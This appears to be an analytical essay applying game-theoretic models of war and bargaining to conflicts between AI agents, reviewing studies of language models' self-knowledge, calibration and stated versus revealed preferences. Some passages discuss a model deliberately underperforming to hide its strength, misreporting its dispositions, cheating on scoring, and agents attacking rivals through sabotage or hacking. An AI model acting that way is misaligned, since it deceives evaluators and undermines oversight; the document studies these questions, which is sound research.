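Fey accepts that beliefs converge in the very long run and that the risk of further war then falls to zero. Before that, a battle can raise the risk. Suppose B knows p, while A knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and a contest would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. If A makes a single demand, its best choice is 0.95. B refuses whenever p is below 0.90, so the chance of war is 90 percent.

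Suppose A first fights a skirmish, which it wins with probability p. If it loses, it cuts its demand to 0.85, and B refuses only if p is below 0.80. But the defeat also makes low values of p more likely, and the chance that p is below 0.80 is now 96 percent. A is less uncertain and asks for less, yet war is more likely than before the skirmish. Even after five straight defeats, the chance of war would be 95 percent, still higher than before the first.

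Fey gets the same result when the skirmish changes p as well as revealing it, although for a narrower range of costs. Letting A make an offer before the skirmish does not help either. Even a weak B that expects the skirmish to reveal its weakness refuses that first offer, because A would take advantage of any type willing to accept.

Fey's argument shows that particular battles can make war more likely, but not that fighting does so on average. If A wins the skirmish in this example, the chance of war falls to about 82 percent. A is equally likely to win or lose, so the average chance of war after the skirmish is 89 percent, down from 90. Fey's formulas imply that one skirmish lowers the average risk whenever the total cost of war is less than half the prize. The convergence claim therefore still holds on average and in the long run, but an agent that has just lost a battle cannot assume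 that peace is closer.

Data from real battles have not settled the matter. Ramsay derived a prediction for each kind of learning. If the sides learn about strength from battles, war should become steadily more likely to end as information builds up. If they learn about resolve, war should become more likely to end at first and then less likely, because the states that were bluffing drop out early and those that remain really want to fight. According to Fey, Ramsay found little support for a link between information from battles and the end of wars, while a later study by Kaplow and Gartzke found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. Fey points out that we should expect mixed results if some battles hasten peace and others delay it.

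### Small and simulated contests between AI agents

None of these models is about AI, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. AI agents could get much of the evidence of a battle without the damage, by fighting over a small prize or in a copy of the disputed system. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if B is strong and 0.78 if B is weak, and A considers the two equally likely. If A wins 15 of 20 simulated contests, the chance that B is weak rises to 72 percent. If A wins 78 of 100, it rises above 99.9 percent. As with other demonstrations, B could hide its strength by losing on purpose, and each side would need the same resources as in a real contest.

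A simulated contest reveals very little about resolve, because B loses nothing by continuing to fight. A small real fight shows only that B will bear small losses. By the time the losses are large enough to show more, much of the damage the agents wanted to avoid has already happened.

When only costs are secret, faster bargaining should reduce fighting. AI agents can make a new offer every second, which governments cannot, and this brings them close to the case where Fearon and Jin find almost no fighting. That result depends on A being unable to stop improving its offers. If A could run a program that makes one offer and never another, it would again be issuing an ultimatum, with an even chance of a contest. Leventoğlu and Tarar's list of things that make private information dangerous likewise includes tactics that lock the sides into war. When strength is secret, by contrast, a program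 that binds A to keep its agreements would make it safer for a weak B to accept an offer. An agent's ability to commit itself could therefore shorten a contest if it commits to a deal, or start one if it commits to a demand.

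## Do AI systems know their own capabilities and values?

Most of the bargaining models described so far assume that B knows how strong it is and how much it would give up to avoid a fight. Researchers can test whether AI systems know such things about themselves by asking an AI model to predict what it will do and comparing the prediction with what it does. Almost every model predicts that it will succeed more often than it does. Models describe their values fluently, but their descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the model that gave them.

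### Predicting success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and separately attempted it. Every model systematically overestimated its success rate.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between estimates and success rates. A forecaster can also fail to distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Suppose B solves five of ten tasks. If it gave each task a 50 percent chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help identify the five it would solve. If it gave 95 percent to the five it solved and 90 percent to the five it failed, it is badly overconfident, but its estimates perfectly separate the successes from the failures.

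Researchers call the ability to separate successes from failures discriminatory power. They usually measure it by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than guessing.

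In a dispute, poor discrimination between the tasks B can solve and those it can't is harder to correct than overconfidence. Anyone with B's past estimates and results can correct for its overconfidence. If B estimates a 90 percent chance of success but succeeds half the time, A can treat that estimate as 50 percent. But if B gives the same estimates to the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails, adjusting those estimates won't help A tell which tasks B will solve.

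*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its ability to solve open problems in mathematics. The researchers asked it to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate the probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it settled nine problems, or 10.3 percent. An estimate of 50 percent for every problem would have done better on a standard score for probability forecasts.

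The model's AUROC was still 0.714. It settled two of the 42 problems it had given a 50 to 59 percent chance of settling, and three of the eight it had given 80 to 89 percent. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the estimates are useful for ranking problems but badly wrong as probabilities. High estimates often reflected real structure that the model could exploit, but it repeatedly treated a plausible first step as most of a proof.

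Part of the gap probably arose because the model chose the problems using its own estimates. Choosing this way tends to favor problems for which the estimates are too high, so the model might have been less overconfident about problems that someone else had chosen.

### Do models act on their estimates?

An agent's estimate of its own capabilities matters in a conflict only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do this by offering them a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers ran 512 series, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would accept only those and earn 50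 cents per offer.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80 percent, it has good reason to accept a contract with an expected value of 60 cents by that estimate, but if the real chance is 50 percent, the expected value is zero. The bad decisions therefore came from inaccurate estimates. The match between estimates and choices also answers the worry that a model's stated estimate might have no connection to what it does.

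Some models learned from losing money. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts and its profits had risen, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's stated confidence fell only a little, and it got no better at telling apart the tasks it could and couldn't do, but being choosier let it use the ability to tell them apart that it already had. For example, a model that accepts 65 percent of the contracts it can fulfil and 35 percent of those it can't earns 15 cents per offer, whereas accepting everything would earn it nothing. No model fully lost its overconfidence, even when it could see its earlier failures.

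Poor self-knowledge also makes it harder for an agent to hide its strength by failing on purpose. Suppose a model can solve 50 questions out of 100, believes it can solve 80, and wants to score 40. It deliberately gets 40 of those 80 wrong and tries to solve the other 40. If it can solve only five in eight of them, it scores 25. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot this way by enough for testers to notice.

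### Estimates during a long task

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chances of success after every step of long software repairs, and most models' estimates did not improve much. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at estimating their chances than the others, and were sometimes worse.

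In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success at several points. The second copy could read the files but not run anything.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
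| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is not good evidence of growing realism. Claude was too pessimistic at the 75 percent mark and became optimistic again when it saw a finished solution. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, close to chance, across these checks and the estimates the models gave before starting work.

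In all three models, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished solution distracts the model by looking plausible. On one task where the solution failed, a copy of the model that had seen only the problem gave a 45 percent chance of success and correctly named the main risk, while a copy that saw the solution gave 82 percent.

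Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT only lowered all its estimates, and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates worked far better, cutting the average gap between estimate and success rate from 0.42 to 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on the failed tasks, so they may have been able to partly tell failures from successes, but the sample was too small to be sure.

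The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long web searches, average confidence was 77 percent, while the success rate was 31 percent. Confidence predicted the outcome well only near the end. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models that process images and text carry out household tasks in simulated homes. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or moved an object without reporting an error, so the model had to notice the problem from what it saw. For instance, a model that has to put a key on a table and drops it on the way is further from finishing the task.

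The models often missed such losses, and often reported progress when nothing had changed. But their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the task went on, and their confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right judgements from wrong ones. The theory of learning by fighting assumes that each side can see who won the last battle. These errors are a problem for the theory because an agent that mistakes a failed attack for a success would learn the wrong lesson.

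### Do stronger models know themselves better?

Some more capable models judge their own abilities better than weaker ones do, but the evidence is mixed. In the programming tests by Barkan and colleagues, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and better at telling which tasks they could solve, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a clearer difference on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public parameters, with two small models on an easier and a harder set of tasks.

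| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overestimate | Success, harder tasks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Task difficulty explains little of this, since each model's overestimate grew by only two or three points on the harder set. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88 percent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An outsider who knew only that the task looked manageable might also have guessed 88 percent, and would have been about right for GLM-5.2 by luck.

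The advantage of larger models may level off beyond a certain size. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had agents predict their own scores on long specialised tasks, and found that a small model was more overconfident than a medium and a large one, which were about equally overconfident. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the agents' calibration, but more information improved it. The mathematics test shows that a frontier model can still be wrong by more than 50 points about problems at the edge of its ability.

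Models may know a little more about their own capabilities than their stated confidence shows. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves in several ways. The models' ratings of their effort or ability usually predicted failure at least as well as their confidence did. Effort ratings worked best for tasks that needed reasoning. An opponent trying to predict whether B would fail might therefore learn more by asking how hard B found the task than how sure it was.

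### Training on outcomes

Training can improve these estimates if it rewards a model for being right about its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of a game-like task and scored the statement once the task had ended. A model that stated confidence c received

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 0.3, a model that says 0.9 gets 0.43 on average and one that says 0.3 gets 0.79. No other answer does better than 0.3, so honesty about its chances earns the model the most.

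On recorded attempts in three environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58, about chance, to 0.68–0.85. When Hathidara trained a live agent in one of these environments, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did its tasks as well as before.

The number of steps taken and the length of the model's output explain part of the first result. A formula that used only these two predicted success about as well as the trained model, or better, in two of the three environments. Hathidara found that some signal remained after removing the effect of both, whereas the untrained model had almost none. The live agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

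The method also needs results from finished attempts. An agent that has never fought a contest has no contest results to train on, and practice on other tasks may not carry over to contests.

### Do models know how they will behave?

To know its own resolve, an agent has to know something about its dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine evaluations of conduct and ability, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking rules while working as an agent, and cheating on how a task is scored. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, from six companies in total. Each frontier model ran both with and without extra reasoning, which made 12 entries.

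In one evaluation, a model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer. They measure this rate for many school and university subjects, ask the model to predict each rate, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the actual rates, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were no help in estimating them. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

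Predicting its own behavior well would not by itself show that a model has self-knowledge. If every AI assistant gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model could predict this about itself from a general idea of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore repeated the questions without asking the model about itself. They asked about "capable AI agents in general", used other models' answers about themselves, and gave the model's measured record to an outside analyst, which was always Claude Sonnet 4.

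| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, after seeing its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The outside analyst, after seeing the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
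| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the items | +0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information helped, but models showed no clear advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the general question seems to have done as well as the personal one. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

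One possible reply is that the models all behave alike, so that there was nothing individual to know. This is true of some evaluations. When the test was how well a model does in different subjects, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was peculiar to the model. In the tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, the figure was as high as 97 percent, and self-prediction was still weak. (On those tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so the difficulty of forecasting may be partly to blame.)

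Another possible explanation is that the models knew but would not say. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true without saying which. Where direct questions had failed, the technique revealed no hidden knowledge either. They acknowledge that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

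Models consistently made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves where a high rate would be harmful, and higher scores for themselves where the question was about ability. Their overconfidence in the programming tests may be another example of this tendency.

Larger models were not detectably better at describing their own behaviour. The correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for small ones, although the margin of error leaves room for a modest improvement. Finetuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of the kind of behaviour in those records. But it also changed how they behaved, so each model had partly learned to describe how it behaved before finetuning.

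Models' self-reports do seem to contain a small signal specific to each model. After controlling for what other models' behaviour would predict, the self-reports that models gave after seeing the items still correlated with their own behaviour at about +0.12. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could come from reading the items well. They also note earlier work in which models learned to predict properties of single responses, and Anthropic's report of models detecting some of their own internal states. Even a model with that sort of access might not know how often it would give in across a hundred disputes.

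### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. Several studies of language models have found that the two agree. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to give money. The ranking in the advice correlated with the stated ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they had ranked lower.

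The agreement weakened when models had to act on a preference by doing better work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no effect. On complex agent tasks, preferences made no detectable difference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices between outcomes predicted 94 percent of its other choices, but the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives.

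Stated preferences may be a poor guide to a model's resolve, because they matched its behavior best when it gave up nothing by acting on them. But the tests of effort are not decisive either, since a model that already tries its hardest on every task can't try harder for a cause it prefers.

How well a model's stated values match the values it acts on can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions with the values they acted on in written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.2. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, only firm preferences counted, and this correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could also decline to choose in the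 dilemmas, many did, and the correlation for many models fell to zero or below.

Some apparent inconsistency arises because a model has to answer a question on which it has no settled preference. In a dispute, B cannot always answer "depends". If A demands 0.65 of the computing block, B must accept or refuse. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that B's stated values would be a fair guide to its choice only where it holds them firmly.

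Details of the situation can also change a model's choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked commercial models about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then put them in charge of an imaginary car. Small changes in the scenario often reversed the answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that an imaginary car reveals nothing, because the model faces no consequences. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a tedious task and to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not like. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

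Models' answers to questionnaires about general character match their behaviour less well than their answers about specific choices. One possible reason is that psychologists wrote the standard questionnaires for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes 300 new items about things that language models do, such as agreeing too readily or refusing too much. The models answered these consistently, but their answers still didn't match their behaviour, except on how wordy they were.

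These findings fit with those of Blandfort and Pawar better than they first seem to. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies lacked a baseline that excluded the model itself. If models have similar preferences, a model's stated preferences can predict both its own behaviour and that of other models. Wang and colleagues found such a similarity. When they ranked types of question by how much each model liked to answer them, the typical correlation between two models was about 0.79. For occupational tasks it was around 0.5 to 0.6, which leaves more room for individual differences.

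### Who has the private information?

B has private information about its resolve if it can predict its own choices better than A can. If A can predict them just as well, B has little private information. A would then be right to give little weight to B's statement that it will fight, even if B is sincere, because B is mostly reporting what AI agents in general would do, with a favourable bias.

An outsider with a record of B's choices may even know more about B than B does. In Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models chose between pairs of options with four features each, such as drugs that differed in safety and effectiveness. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted about 80 percent of its new ones. When the model was asked which feature had mattered most, its answer matched the formula's only 61 percent of the time. The formula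 only estimates how the model weighed the features, so some of these mismatches could be the formula's mistakes. The outside analyst in Blandfort and Pawar's tests likewise made better use of a model's record than the model did.

Much the same may be true of capability. When Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their results in different subjects after seeing the questions, the predictions correlated with the results at +0.43. Answers to the general question correlated at +0.40, and other models' actual results at +0.83. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model has private knowledge of its strength, since the model may be responding to signs of difficulty that anyone could see.

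This conclusion covers only what a model could learn by introspection. B may still know things that A doesn't, such as its instructions, the jobs it has to finish, how many machines its owner can spare, or a flaw it has found in A's software. These can give B private information about how much the prize is worth to it and about its chance of winning, even if it has no special insight into how it would weigh a loss. A may also lack the evidence that the outsiders in these studies had. If it has never seen B's record, or that of any similar model, it may know less about B than B does.

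### From tasks to contests

The capability measurements above all use tasks with a fixed standard of success. A model could be well calibrated on software repairs and still be unable to predict how often it would beat another agent that was trying to stop it. The conduct tests have a similar limit, because a model that gives in to a user's objection loses nothing it was trying to keep.

A direct test would be to ask two agents for their chances of beating each other and the smallest share they would accept, then run the contest many times and compare their forecasts with those of outsiders. None of the studies above did this. Neither did Payne's crisis games, in which the models forecast their opponents' moves but not their own chances of winning.

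The closest evidence on values comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in games with a partner. It compared the predictions with the choices only in the final round, when a model had no later moves to plan for. They differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received. The differences in what the partner received and in the effect on a shared environment varied with the game and the model. How much an agent cares about its own payoff is a large part of its resolve, so an opponent that relied on an agent's answers could misjudge how hard the agent would bargain.

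## Does shared ignorance prevent conflict?

Two agents can often settle more easily when neither knows a fact than when only one does. Neither can use the fact to hold out for more, and neither has to worry that the other is hiding it. This works as long as both draw the same conclusions from what they know.

Suppose A's chance of winning, p, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and neither agent knows which. A contest would reduce each agent's payoff by 0.05. Both bargain as if p were 0.6, so A would accept 0.55 and B would accept 0.35. Both would therefore accept any deal that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65.

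The same reasoning applies to resolve. In the earlier example, p was 0.6, A's cost was 0.05, and B knew whether its own cost was 0.02 or 0.20. If B doesn't know its own cost either, it acts on the average of 0.11 and accepts an offer of 0.29. The table compares the outcomes when A makes a single offer.

| What A doesn't know | Does B know it? | A's best offer to B | Chance of a contest | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
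|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether p is 0.4 or 0.8 | Yes | 0.15 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Whether p is 0.4 or 0.8 | No | 0.35 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Whether B's cost is 0.02 or 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 | 50% | 0.675 | 0.29 |
| Whether B's cost is 0.02 or 0.20 | No | 0.29 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.29 |

B does equally well on average whether or not it knows. A gains the value that the contests would have destroyed, and keeps all of it because A makes the only offer.

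Whether shared ignorance of B's resolve prevents conflict depends on why B is ignorant. If B doesn't know how many of its jobs a contest would ruin, it can weigh the possibilities and accept an offer of 0.29. But B may instead be unable to predict its own behaviour, as many language models are. If training has already determined how B will respond to that offer, a resolute B will refuse it even if B couldn't have predicted this, and A faces the same risk as if B had known its type.

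### When the same evidence leads to different estimates

Suppose A and B look at the same evidence, and A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 while B puts its own at 0.45. If fighting would do each side damage worth 0.05 of the prize, A will accept no less than 0.70 of the prize and B no less than 0.40. Those shares add up to 1.10, so no division satisfies both.

To state the general condition, let pA be A's estimate of its own chance and pB be B's estimate of its own. No deal is possible if (pA − cA) + (pB − cB) is more than 1, which is the same as

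pA + pB − 1 > cA + cB.

The left side is the agents' combined optimism, the amount by which their estimated chances of winning sum to more than 1. In the example it is 0.20, twice the total cost of fighting. B's estimate can cause conflict here even though B thinks it is more likely to lose than to win.

Smaller disagreements do not prevent a settlement. If A's estimate were 0.65 and B's 0.40, combined optimism would be 0.05, and any share for A between 0.60 and 0.65 would still satisfy both. A settlement is possible as long as combined optimism does not exceed the total cost of a contest, so agents that would lose little by fighting have to agree closely about who would win.

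Agents can avoid conflict more easily when they disagree about resolve than when they disagree about capability. Suppose both agree that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6, but A thinks B's cost of fighting averages 0.11 while B thinks it is 0.05. A offers B a 0.29 share of what is in dispute, B wants 0.35, and they fight. A could have prevented the fight by offering more, because it would rather concede up to 0.45 than fight. But if the agents disagree too much about p, no offer that one would make is good enough for the other.

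### Can rational agents both be optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength, and political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism can't explain war if both sides are rational, start from a common prior, and fight only if both choose to.

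In one example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can bet on who has the higher number, but only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. If Alice thinks only about her own roll, she should bet if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to bet, he has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, she can then at best tie and lose the fee, so she should refuse. Once both refuse with a 4, the same reasoning rules out betting with a 5. That leaves only sixes, which always tie, so neither ever bets.

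Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. Suppose both sides choose to fight in some situations where either could have had a settlement that gives A a share s and B the rest. Over those situations, A's average chance of winning must be at least s + cA, and B's at least 1 − s + cB, which add up to more than 1. But both sides know that they are about to fight and share a prior, so their average chances must add up to exactly 1. Such situations therefore cannot arise in equilibrium. Intuitively, if two countries know that they are about to fight and can still talk, one of them will want to propose a deal.

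Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this result comes from letting one side impose peace. In their example, which has no uncertainty, each side wins with probability 0.5 and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. A fixed settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side with 0.2 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose peace by choosing the settlement.

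Fey and Ramsay adapted their proof from work on trading risky assets, where it makes sense to let either party refuse because nobody can force a trade. Slantchev and Tarar point out another difference between trade and war. A trader with good news wants to hide it so that the other party will trade, while a country with a strong army wants its opponent to know, and a country with a weak army wants to look strong. A show of willingness to fight may therefore be a bluff, so an opponent can't learn as much from it as Alice learns from Bob.

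Slantchev and Tarar find mutual optimism in the ultimatum model instead. A thinks B is probably weak and makes a low offer, which B refuses because it is strong. Fey and Ramsay had already objected that A is no longer optimistic by the time war starts, because the refusal reveals B's strength. Their objection holds if there are two possible types of B, but it can fail if there are three. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If A initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is the strongest type and a one-in-three chance that it is the middle type, A makes an offer that only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A thinks there is a 47 percent chance that B is the strongest type. If A could make one more offer, it would still risk an offer that the strongest type refuses.

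Uncertainty about resolve can also let rational agents stay optimistic about winning. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) argues that a country may attack because it has good news about its strength or because it cares greatly about the outcome. Its opponent can't tell which, so its eagerness to fight is weak evidence that it expects to win. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because their resolve was high. Public predictions of a quick victory don't show that leaders expect one, because leaders have political reasons to make them whatever they believe.

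### When one side can start a contest

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay answer Slantchev and Tarar by dropping the requirement that both sides agree to fight. They object that only one side in the ultimatum model has private information, and that A's optimism there is about whether B will accept its offer. They compare war to the lights in offices shared by two students each. If a light is on when only one student is in, as well as when both are, the presence of both cannot explain why it is on. They prove that, if either side can start a war, any model with a fixed settlement that produces wars produces some without mutual optimism.

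*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows how weak the link between optimism and war can be. In one example, each side is equally likely to be able to attack with a new technology such as poison gas, only defend against it, or do neither. Each side knows only its own type. The table gives side A's chance of winning.

| | B can attack with it | B can only defend | B can do neither |
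|---|---|---|---|
| A can attack with it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A can only defend | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A can do neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peace gives each side half. Suppose a war costs each side 0.05. When two sides that can only defend meet, neither attacks, even though such a side wins with probability 0.57 on average, which seems to make war worth 0.52. In equilibrium, only sides with the offensive technology attack, and they do so whatever the other side chooses. The choice of a side that can only defend therefore matters only against an opponent that stays peaceful. It would beat such an opponent just half the time, so attacking would be worth 0.45, less than peace.

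The same reasoning can lead two sides to fight even when each thinks war is a bad idea. In a second example, one type in three has a weakness that the others can exploit. A side without the weakness wins with probability 0.55 on average, which is too low to justify war at a cost of 0.10. But if it expects every other side without the weakness to attack, its own choice matters only against a vulnerable opponent, which it would beat with probability 0.65, so it attacks. This example also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so whether there is war depends only on what the sides expect of each other.

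Giving one side more information can end the peace between two optimistic sides. In the poison gas example, suppose one side learns which type it faces. If it has the offensive technology, it will no longer attack an opponent that can defend. An uninformed defender must therefore consider that a peaceful opponent may have the offensive technology. The defender would beat such an opponent with probability 0.7, which is enough to make it attack. Fey and Ramsay prove that fully informing one side of any mutually optimistic pair has this effect.

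Whether optimism can cause a contest therefore depends partly on who can start one. If both sides must agree, each should treat the other's agreement as a warning, but if either can act alone, one optimistic side is enough to create some risk. AI agents would usually be able to act alone, because sabotage and hacking need no consent. A company that hosts both agents could change this by blocking attacks and letting either agent send the dispute to a fixed settlement procedure. This would keep the peace, but it would have the drawback Slantchev and Tarar describe, that one agent might have to accept less than it expects from fighting.

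None of this applies to agents that start from different priors. In the dice game, Alice takes Bob's willingness to bet as evidence about his die. But if B thinks A reasons badly, it will attribute A's willingness to fight to a mistake. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge in their 2007 paper that different priors can make war possible again even when both sides must choose it. They also show that, under their rules, sides that ignore bad news or fail to notice what silence implies still never both choose war, provided they never rule out the truth and their errors follow a certain regular pattern.

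### Attitudes to risk

For an agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities, uncertainty about p adds no further risk. If p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning. The agent's attitude toward staking the whole prize on a contest does matter. Fearon notes that if both sides dislike such gambles, a bargaining range exists even when fighting costs nothing. If the agents like such gambles, as in the earlier examples, there may be no bargaining range even when they agree exactly about p.

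Some agents may also treat an unknown chance differently from a known one. If A and B both plan for the worst, A assumes that p is 0.4 and B assumes that it is 0.8. A will then accept as little as 0.35 of the prize and B as little as 0.15, so the range of deals acceptable to both is half as wide as the whole prize. If both plan for the best, A demands at least 0.75 and B at least 0.55, and they fight because these demands add up to more than the whole prize. Shared ignorance can therefore make a deal easy or impossible, depending on how designers have taught the agents to handle it.

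An agent that doesn't know its own costs takes a bigger gamble by fighting. B accepted 0.29 because it weighted a possible loss of 0.20 only by its probability. If B feared large losses more than this and counted the 0.20 as 0.30, its average cost would be 0.16, and it would accept 0.24. Not knowing its own resolve would then make B willing to settle for less.

### When the truth comes out later

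Suppose A and B don't know whether p is 0.4 or 0.8 and agree that A gets 0.60. If they later find out that p is 0.8, A could get 0.75 by fighting. If p is 0.4, B could get 0.55 by fighting, but the deal gives it only 0.40. Either way, one of them will want to reopen the deal, and it can do so if agreements are voluntary in Fey and Ramsay's sense. Both would keep the original terms in either case only if a contest cost each side at least 0.20.

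Agents can reopen a deal without a contest. If both learn the true value of p at the same time, they can agree on a new division, such as 0.80 for A if p is 0.8 or 0.40 if p is 0.4. They could also write both divisions into the original agreement. A would still get 0.60 on average, and neither side would have a reason to fight once they learned p. This works only if both can see the result and can still divide the prize. B can't hand back computing hours it has already used, so a series of short agreements may be safer than a long one. A contest is more likely if only one agent learns the value of p.

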